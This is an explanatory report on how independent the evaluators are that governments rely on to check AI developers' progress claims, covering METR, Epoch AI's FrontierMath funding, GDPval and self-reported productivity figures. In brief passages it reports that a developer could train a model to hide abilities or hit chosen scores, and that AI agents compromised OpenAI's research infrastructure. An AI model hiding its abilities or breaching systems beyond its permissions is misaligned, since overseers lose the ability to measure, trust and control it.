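# How independent are the assessments governments use to check AI companies' claims about progress?

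## What independence means when governments check AI companies' claims

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence, or plan budgets around what it may soon be able to do, need some idea of how fast it is advancing. Developers, the companies that train and sell advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold most of the detailed evidence. Officials who want a second opinion turn to evaluators that test developers' models or review their claims, research groups that track scores on standard tests, state-run testing institutes, and international panels of scientists that summarise the evidence. These assessors differ a good deal in how freely they can reach and publish their own judgement. Many get data, model access, staff or money from the developers, or from philanthropies that worry about AI risk.

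In March 2025, responding to a White House request for ideas on a national AI plan, the AI developer Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, operate any interface a person doing digital work uses, pursue complex tasks alone for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic was firmer, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. As evidence, it cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its own newest products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code.

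This is an executive claim, a public statement by a developer's leader about how fast AI is advancing or when a very capable system will arrive. Alongside it, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, much wider use of AI in federal agencies, and stronger government capacity to test models. Some of these measures would help Anthropic's business whether or not the date was right, so an official had good reason to check the date before acting on it.

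The official, like anybody else, can test the models on sale against the definition and plot how quickly scores have risen. But Anthropic based the forecast on "current research trajectories", and the best evidence about those is inside the company: results from unreleased models, plans for the next training runs, and the share of research that AI already does. The official could also wait to see whether the forecast comes true, but the period that Anthropic named has only now begun, more than a year after the White House published its plan, and somebody still has to judge what counts as "most disciplines".

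So officials ask other organizations. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI agents and reviews what developers write about risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that assesses advanced models. Britain's, the UK AI Security Institute, has tested them since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large group of experts, has its secretariat at the same institute. The United Nations created its own scientific panel in 2025.

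### Four ways to depend on a developer

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources that AI testing needs, offers a useful definition of independence. Under this definition, evaluators use their own judgement to choose methods and interpret results, and they report their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests and to continue their work over time. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions but not others; for example, it might be free to publish whatever it likes but rely on access that could end next month.

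Dependence on developers for **evidence and access** is the most widespread kind. Nine days after Anthropic's submission, the same White House office received METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), in which METR described its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as work "in partnership with their respective developers". An official who checked Anthropic's submission against METR's was therefore relying on an evaluator that knew unreleased models through developers' cooperation. Developers grant this access by voluntary agreement and can withdraw it. The access is also usually narrow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators have only sent queries to a model through an external interface, without seeing the systems in which the developer uses it.

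Developers that give assessors more access tend to keep control over what gets published. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see extensive internal data but kept a contractual right to remove non-public information from the published report. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence showed.

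**Staff** are a second kind of tie. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and many of them have worked for developers or may do so later. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on evaluators and developer staff who share professional and social networks and hold similar views about the nature of AI risk. Their worry is a monoculture, in which nobody involved thinks to ask certain questions. (Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations themselves and want governments to look beyond catastrophic risks, so they have a stake in how this field develops. The overlap in staff is real all the same.)

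**Money** is the tie outsiders look for first. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that relies on repeat business from the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy. Payment can also come in kind. METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which developers meter and sell the use of their models. Adan and colleagues sensibly grade such support by whether the provider can take it back at will. By that standard, an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant for its term once the grant is made, but has only partial control over a developer's free credits.

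The last dependency is on **tests run by the companies**. With each new model, a developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports its own tests and sometimes those of outsiders. An assessor who builds a trend line or literature review on those scores inherits all the developer's choices, including which tests to run, how many attempts to allow, and which version of the model to use. Thurnherr and colleagues see a clear conflict of interest, especially when governments use the results to write rules, and note that a developer could train a model to hide an ability or hit a chosen score. They say the practice persists because much of the expertise and data that good tests require is inside the companies.

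### In fact and in appearance

None of these ties proves that anyone's judgement was compromised. Auditors have long dealt with this problem, and their terms are useful here. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for audits of public bodies and programmes, splits independence into two parts. Independence of mind, which other auditors call independence in fact, means that no influence compromised the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's judgement had been compromised.

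An evaluator's apparent independence may not match their actual independence. One who gets free tokens and an office pass from an AI company may still judge its claims fairly, while one with no financial ties may go easy on former colleagues there. Officials cannot observe an evaluator's motives, so they have to rely mostly on appearance when they make a decision. Evidence about actual independence tends to arrive later, when somebody repeats the test, an evaluator with different ties examines the same question, or events show who was right.

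GAO also lists threats to independence that auditors must look for, and most have a counterpart among AI evaluators. Relying on income from the audited body is a self-interest threat, and a long association with its staff is a familiarity threat. Undue influence threats include outside interference with the scope of the work, unreasonable time limits, and power to influence the report's content inappropriately. A developer's broad right to redact an evaluator's report comes close to the last of these, and how close depends on whether the developer can remove a finding because it is unfavourable. GAO tells auditors to weigh threats together as well as singly, since small ones can add up, and then to apply safeguards, such as having another organisation redo part of the work. A large difference is that a law or contract often obliges a public body to admit its auditors, whereas an AI developer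 that dislikes an evaluator can usually decline to invite it back.

### Independent of whom?

GAO defines independence in relation to the party responsible for the subject of the audit, and the party that orders the audit does not matter in the same way. Applied to AI, this would require independence only from the developer, which is not enough because claims about the speed of AI progress affect many other interests.

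In the same 2025 submission, Anthropic told the White House that in its own tests R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had answered most questions about making biological weapons. The result may well be correct, but it came from a competitor that was asking in the same document for tighter limits on the chips Chinese firms could buy.

Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR published its assessment of Anthropic in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public. News that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before also matters to investors valuing its shares, whatever METR intended by publishing it.

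Several large funders of AI evaluation belong to or grew out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as a leading risk. Governments also both fund evaluators and hire them. The UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders, and METR has a contract with the European AI Office. A British official who consults METR is therefore consulting a body that the British government helps fund. This matters little if the official is asking about Anthropic, but it matters more if the question is about the institute's own work.

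### Which way the pressure pushes

Dependence on a company does not always bias an assessment in its favor, but on questions of risk it plausibly does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that assessors' need for access to the next model may create implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger that access. For AI evaluators this is still mostly an argument from incentives, although researchers in other fields have measured what happens when the inspected firm pays the inspector.

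An assessor can be hard on a company and still share its view of how quickly AI is improving. A developer that is courting investors or asking for power stations gains when people believe its models are improving quickly. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe are also likely to find fast progress credible, since they often give because they believe dangerous systems may be near. The same is true of many people who choose to work as evaluators.

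METR's published reviews fit this pattern. In May 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked a possible large acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani add that, in METR's view, the public version of the report understated the acceleration. These criticisms are unwelcome to Anthropic as a manager of risk, and they all point towards faster progress.

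The pattern has at least two possible explanations, and it is not enough on its own to show which is right. METR's staff may have been readier than others to see acceleration, or Anthropic may really have been speeding up and played it down. METR openly says it expects that AI systems will probably, at some point, be able to do most of what humans can do, and it warns that humanity could lose control of them. GAO treats convictions as a threat to independence when they are strong enough to affect objectivity, and Kalkar and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. Evaluators may hold views as long as those views do not determine their findings in advance.

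A developer's own interest can also change with its audience. Rapid progress helps a company that is pitching to investors or asking for more electricity. In a risk report, it can mean that the company has crossed one of its thresholds and has to answer for it, so the company is tempted to understate its progress there.

People who worry about AI don't accept every sign of rapid progress. Redwood Research works on AI risk and has investigated incidents alongside METR. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it doubted what the productivity figure from a staff survey measured and wanted a third party to run the survey.

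### Two reports from the same data

Bias is only part of the difficulty, because honest evaluators also make mistakes. Suppose an official thinks a developer's claim of rapid progress has a 20% chance of being true, and an honest evaluator then supports it. Out of 1,000 such claims, 200 would be true and 800 false. If the evaluator supports 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, it will support 120 true claims and 160 false ones. The official should now give the claim a 120 in 280 chance of being true, or about 43%.

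A second, equally reliable evaluator gathers its own evidence. Among the claims the first evaluator supported, it supports 72 of the 120 true ones and 32 of the 160 false ones. That leaves 72 true claims among 104, so belief rises to about 69%. Odds give the same result more quickly. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and each supporting report triples the odds, so two reports raise them to 9 to 4, or about 69%. But the second tripling is valid only if the reports are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one verdict doesn't help us predict the other.

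If the second evaluator instead works from the first one's data and always reaches the same answer, it supports the same 280 claims, and the official's confidence that a supported claim is true should stay at 43%. Ten such reports would not change it. If the second evaluator repeats the first one's answer half the time and gathers fresh evidence the other half, the two would agree in supporting 96 true claims and 96 false ones, and the official's confidence should be exactly 50%. The mistake is to count the same evidence twice, which can happen even when nobody lies or is biased.

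The same arithmetic applies to evaluators who lean toward one answer. Suppose an evaluator is inclined to see fast progress, and supports 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Its support raises the official's belief only from 20% to 27%. If it declines to support the claim, belief drops to about 6%, compared with 11% after a refusal from the even-handed evaluator. An official who knows about the lean can give less weight to an expected verdict and more to a surprising one, which is a practical reason to make evaluators disclose their ties.

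Assessments usually fall somewhere between repeating a company's claims and examining them afresh. The main measurement in METR's November assessment was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR added its own analysis and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff to what the company had already published. Still, an official who counted an Anthropic statement, METR's assessment and a newspaper article about that assessment as three confirmations would be relying on largely the same internal data each time. METR also looked beyond Anthropic. It estimated that scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models alone, and at 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

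## What AI companies report about their own models and staff

Many outside assessments start from numbers that a developer produced about itself. METR's November assessment of Anthropic did, and so does any trend line that includes scores a developer reported when it launched a model. How developers produce these numbers therefore affects what officials hear, even from outsiders.

Outside testers rely on the developer for access and information even when they run the tests themselves. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided two versions of the model, access to its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire. Because METR had seen sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge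 the result but doesn't let them check it. A month earlier, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) had advised outsiders on designing tests. Such advice is useful because a tester who sets a model up badly will understate what it can do, but it also gives the developer some influence over the method.

### System cards and launch scores

A typical system card reports the model's scores on public benchmarks and the results of the company's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and of tests for deception and other misbehaviour. It also gives the company's view of whether the model has crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

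The developer chooses the tests, the model version, the number of attempts, how long the model may reason, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. These choices can change a score considerably without anybody cheating. When OpenAI researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more carefully on one of the company's own tests, the share of comparisons it won rose by 5 percentage points. A 5-point gap between two companies' models could therefore come entirely from the instructions. If one company also allows more reasoning or more attempts, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

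The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how unsettled companies' self-reported scores can be. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced near-perfect results on several hard tests, including 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI had paid for. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced one headline result to the harness, the software used to run the model, and reported that OpenAI had changed scores in its post after publication. Most of the changes favoured Astra, though two of Anthropic's scores also went up. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That is fair, so a two-point lead on a launch chart is weak evidence that one model is better.

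According to The Next Web, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examines a closely related practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

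Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error that averages zero. If the company publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10 points. Testing many versions is a normal part of development, and the bias goes away if somebody retests the chosen version and publishes the new score.

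Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. A developer with more of the data can train its models towards what the site's visitors like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, saying that any developer was free to submit more models, but nobody seriously denies that private testing happened. The researchers could detect it because the hidden versions answered questions on a public website. When a company repeats a test on its own computers, outsiders cannot count the attempts.

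### GDPval

OpenAI also builds tests, including GDPval, which compares models with human professionals on office work. Tejal Patwardhan, one of GDPval's creators, told Axios (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025) that it was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI", or artificial general intelligence.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, using an OpenAI model to sort digital tasks from other tasks. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request,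 often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, legal brief or slide deck. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two unlabelled products, one by the model and one by a human. The main results come from 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Each model tried each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human product 47.6% of the time. Later models passed 50%, and the best in one update reached about 74%.

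This is careful work, and better than most tests of its kind, but OpenAI's choices shape the result. Patwardhan and colleagues are open about several of them. They ran Claude through its consumer app so that it could use Anthropic's new tools for making files, and they ran OpenAI's models with web search, code execution and extra software. Both decisions are defensible, but they mean the results reflect the tools as well as the models. Graders may have guessed which company's model they were reading, since xAI's model, Grok, sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

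The bigger problem is that "AI matches professionals on 74% of tasks" can be misread as a statement about jobs when it is quoted outside the paper. The figure combines wins and ties on well-specified assignments, each with all the context supplied. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that needs proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people, and they found that models did worse when the request contained less context. An official who quotes the figure should say that OpenAI designed the test and explain what it excludes.

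A rival benchmark gives some idea of how much the choice of tasks matters. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of the economy. They work for SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries. They picked fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. The two tests score models differently, so their percentages don't measure the same thing, although each appears to measure how well AI does valuable work.

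Independent organisations also republish company results. Epoch AI says on its GDPval page that it takes the results from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of running the test itself. A reader who sees the same scores there and in an OpenAI announcement may still count them as two sources.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines whether higher GDPval scores predict anything outside the test. It compares how much GPT-5.6 had improved on tasks relevant to 19 business departments with how much faster each department's use of the top models had grown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34, which means the benchmark accounts for about 12% of the variation in usage growth between departments. With only 19 data points, chance alone would produce a correlation at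 least that strong about 15% of the time. OpenAI's economists concluded that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but miss much of what drives it, and even that seems to slightly overstate the benchmark's predictive value.

### Eight times as much code

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research depend on what happens inside the companies, which model benchmarks don't measure. The main evidence is what the companies publish about their own staff.

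The most quoted figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) noted when the paper appeared in June that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. Favaro and Clark reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and that in the second quarter of the year the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

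Anthropic's leaders had earlier put Claude's share of the code at 90% or more. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that figure included scripts and experimental code, while the measured figure of 80% counts only production code that the company could attribute to Claude.

Favaro and Clark also call the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality, but they don't say how large the overstatement is. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate its size. He gives his own view, which some of his colleagues dispute.

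1. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do (choosing experiments, reading results, talking to colleagues). If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.
2. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. In METR's earlier trial of programmers, those who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Taking 1.83 as a rough middle value, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and output rises about 2.1 times.
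3. A company's progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Kwa uses a formula that raises the gain in researchers' output to the power of 0.55. A gain of 2.8 then speeds up overall progress by about 1.8 times, and a gain of 2.1 speeds it up by about 1.5 times.

So the same eightfold figure could mean that Anthropic improves its models about 50% to 80% faster than it would without AI. None of the constants in Kwa's calculation is well established. The calculation also assumes that AI helps only with code; if AI makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, the first step gives 3.2 instead of 2.8. Kwa's best estimate of the gain per researcher is about 2.5. In April, Anthropic estimated in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the overall speed-up was "well short of" a doubling, but Kwa could not examine that estimate because the company has not published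 its method.

Some of Anthropic's other measurements used Claude to grade Claude models. In one, the company gave its models the first part of real research sessions and asked for the next step, and another Claude model judged whether the suggestion was better than what the human researcher had done. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and at these the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reported the first result in the main text, with a warning about how it chose the moments, and the second in a footnote.

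### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Favaro and Clark also cite a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of research by METR.

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They misjudged the direction of the effect even though they had no product to sell.

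If tasks seem to take 0.8 times as long with AI but actually take 1.19 times as long, the person has overestimated AI's speedup by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the fourfold estimate by Anthropic's staff to about 2.7, which is still a very large gain. There is no strong reason to expect their error to be exactly the same. Kwa attributes part of the programmers' mistake to inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's researchers are used to. But Anthropic's researchers work for the company that makes the tool, unlike METR's programmers.

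The trial tested models from early 2025, and its 19% figure is now badly out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models appeared to speed programmers up substantially. METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to make the work much faster and didn't want to do it by hand. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 60% on the other four. The true saving is 30%, but if programmers withhold those four tasks, the measured saving will be only 10%. Many programmers now also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task is a less useful measure than it was.

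METR's experiment gives officials the best reason to distrust what staff say about their own productivity, but that kind of experiment has become hard to run on the people whose productivity matters most. Outsiders can learn something from public code. Epoch AI studied contributions to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each one without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. But most of what an AI company's researchers do never reaches a public repository.

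### What only the companies can show

Favaro and Clark argue that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. They have an interest in saying so, but they are right. No outsider knew how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing until Anthropic published the figure. An official who ignored all company data would have little evidence about the period between public releases, which is when research acceleration would first appear.

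In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring itself. But it also reported that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It warned that figures such as the amount of code are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

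The same post also includes details that reflect badly on OpenAI. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for its newest models for two weeks. In August, new security rules cut its Astra models' computing power by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. Only OpenAI had the numbers showing that the total amount of work hardly changed, which anyone designing a rule to slow down a particular model would want to know.

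When a company publishes unflattering facts about itself, those facts deserve some extra credence. The rest of the publication may be less reliable, and the company may not have disclosed every unflattering fact. OpenAI's disclosures also supported its argument that developers should have to track progress towards self-improving AI in public.

A paper's title page may not show all of its authors' ties to an AI company. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many tokens of AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The title page lists Columbia, Wharton and Duke alongside OpenAI, but the acknowledgements disclose that two of the academics worked on the paper as paid contractors for OpenAI. The data may be accurate, though tokens measure how much people use AI, not how much they get done.

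Officials could ask for better data than what the companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power between uses, and how much it spends on computing compared with staff. The paper suggests that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. If every company had to report the same measures on fixed dates, none could release figures only for its good quarters. The companies would still produce the figures themselves, so someone else would have to check a sample of them.

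## Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that began work in 2022, does much of the outside checking of developers' scores. It had 21 full-time staff at the start of 2026. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, and runs benchmarks on new models. Officials use the results. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reports citations by the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency, and briefings for members of the US Congress and for the British government's AI directorate.

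Part of Epoch's appeal is that it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. In a testimonial that Epoch published, Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that federal policy people in Washington don't suspect it of "motivated reasoning". An official checking a company executive's claim would want a source with that reputation, so it matters how Epoch handled its best-known project.

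### OpenAI's commission

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch keeps nearly all of them secret so that they don't end up in models' training data. A program checks the answers. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

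Epoch did not at first disclose who had paid for FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see both them and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement but got it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its new model, o3.

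At that launch, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The Decoder noted that Epoch updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see the solutions.

The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The contractor wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch had told the mathematicians not to email each other about the problems or use shared online editors, but had not actively told them that OpenAI was paying. The contractor had also heard, second-hand, that OpenAI held the answers.

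Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied, "We made a mistake." He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder, or the funder's access to the benchmark, until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. This restriction explains why the public didn't know, but it is a weaker explanation for why the mathematicians didn't. By Epoch's own later account, the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), by its director Jaime Sevilla, adds that Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked.

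Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. But a company that owns a test could benefit from it without training on it, by running it on dozens of small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Several people raised this worry in comments on the complaint. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that even a written promise would help much, since nobody outside the company could check it.

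An OpenAI researcher denied both kinds of use. A timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the researcher as saying that OpenAI downloaded FrontierMath long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing the final version of the model. Nobody has produced evidence against this, but it rests on OpenAI's word. Besiroglu's reply had also given the impression that Epoch already held back a set of problems from OpenAI as a check, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it. Glazer believed the 25% figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it.

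The timing of the disclosure mattered to government. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to give Trump administration officials a closed-door briefing at the end of January. An official who had looked up FrontierMath over Christmas to judge o3 would have found a secret test by a respected institute and, at most, a footnote about support. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had deliberately staged the presentation to look closer to artificial general intelligence than it was. The evidence doesn't establish that, but it does show that OpenAI controlled when the public learned of its role, which was the day it announced a record.

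### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% when Epoch ran FrontierMath on it independently. According to a TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana, OpenAI had not exactly lied, because its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The higher December score, 25%, came from what OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, called "aggressive test-time compute settings", which give the model far more computing power to reason with.

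The 15-point gap between o3's scores, 25% on 180 problems and 10% on 290, is too large to be luck, since chance would typically shift the difference by about 4 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and notes that the two tests used different sets of problems. The different problems probably explain only part of the gap. In December o3 had solved about 45 of the 180 problems. If the larger set kept all of those 180 except the ten that Epoch made public, the same answers would have earned at least 12%, even if o3 failed every new problem.

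The released o3 also differed from the December version. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made it cheaper to run and more useful in general. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs another hard benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, likewise described the public o3 as a different model that used less computing power.

Both figures can be right. The first shows how far OpenAI could push the technology with a large budget, and the second shows what customers got four months later. An official deciding how soon to prepare for such systems might care more about the first. But OpenAI put that figure in the headline, and readers had to wait until April for an outsider to measure the second. Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had made the model and owned the test, which is decent evidence that OpenAI's funding had not kept Epoch from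 reporting unfavorable results.

### Did access help OpenAI's later models?

OpenAI later commissioned 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and Epoch made the held-back sets it had promised. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the original tiers but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and could not see the other 20.

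If access had helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems the company could see. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 Pro did the opposite, solving 5 of the 28 visible problems and 10 of the 20 hidden ones. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the hidden problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the visible ones. In the original tiers, however, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest.

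Epoch reported that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. That is fair, but with only 53 held-back problems, the 10-point difference is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of about 25 points. Tier 4 is the better test, since OpenAI had the statements of the 53 problems and its mathematicians could have worked out the answers. The Tier 4 results show no sign that access helped.

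A much larger distortion came from mistakes in the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June, reported in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, was 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the benchmark.

When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. Epoch now treats about 57% as the highest score a model could have reached on the original tiers, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was close to 88% of what was possible. For a year and a half, FrontierMath badly understated AI progress in mathematics to anyone who used it to judge that progress, including officials. OpenAI had no reason to want this, and its funding doesn't explain it. But secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, because only a few outsiders could look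 at the problems.

### Clients and donors

Epoch changed its rules after the complaint. In June 2025 Sevilla promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer developers equal access, tell contributors who was paying, and name the funders at release. He admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the company's FrontierMath scores. A few weeks later Epoch released Tier 4, which was already under way, on the old terms, but this time it disclosed them.

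The new rules apply more clearly to a later project, which asks models to solve problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, paid for the pilot, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on these open problems. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and has committed to sell it on the same terms to every buyer and never exclusively.

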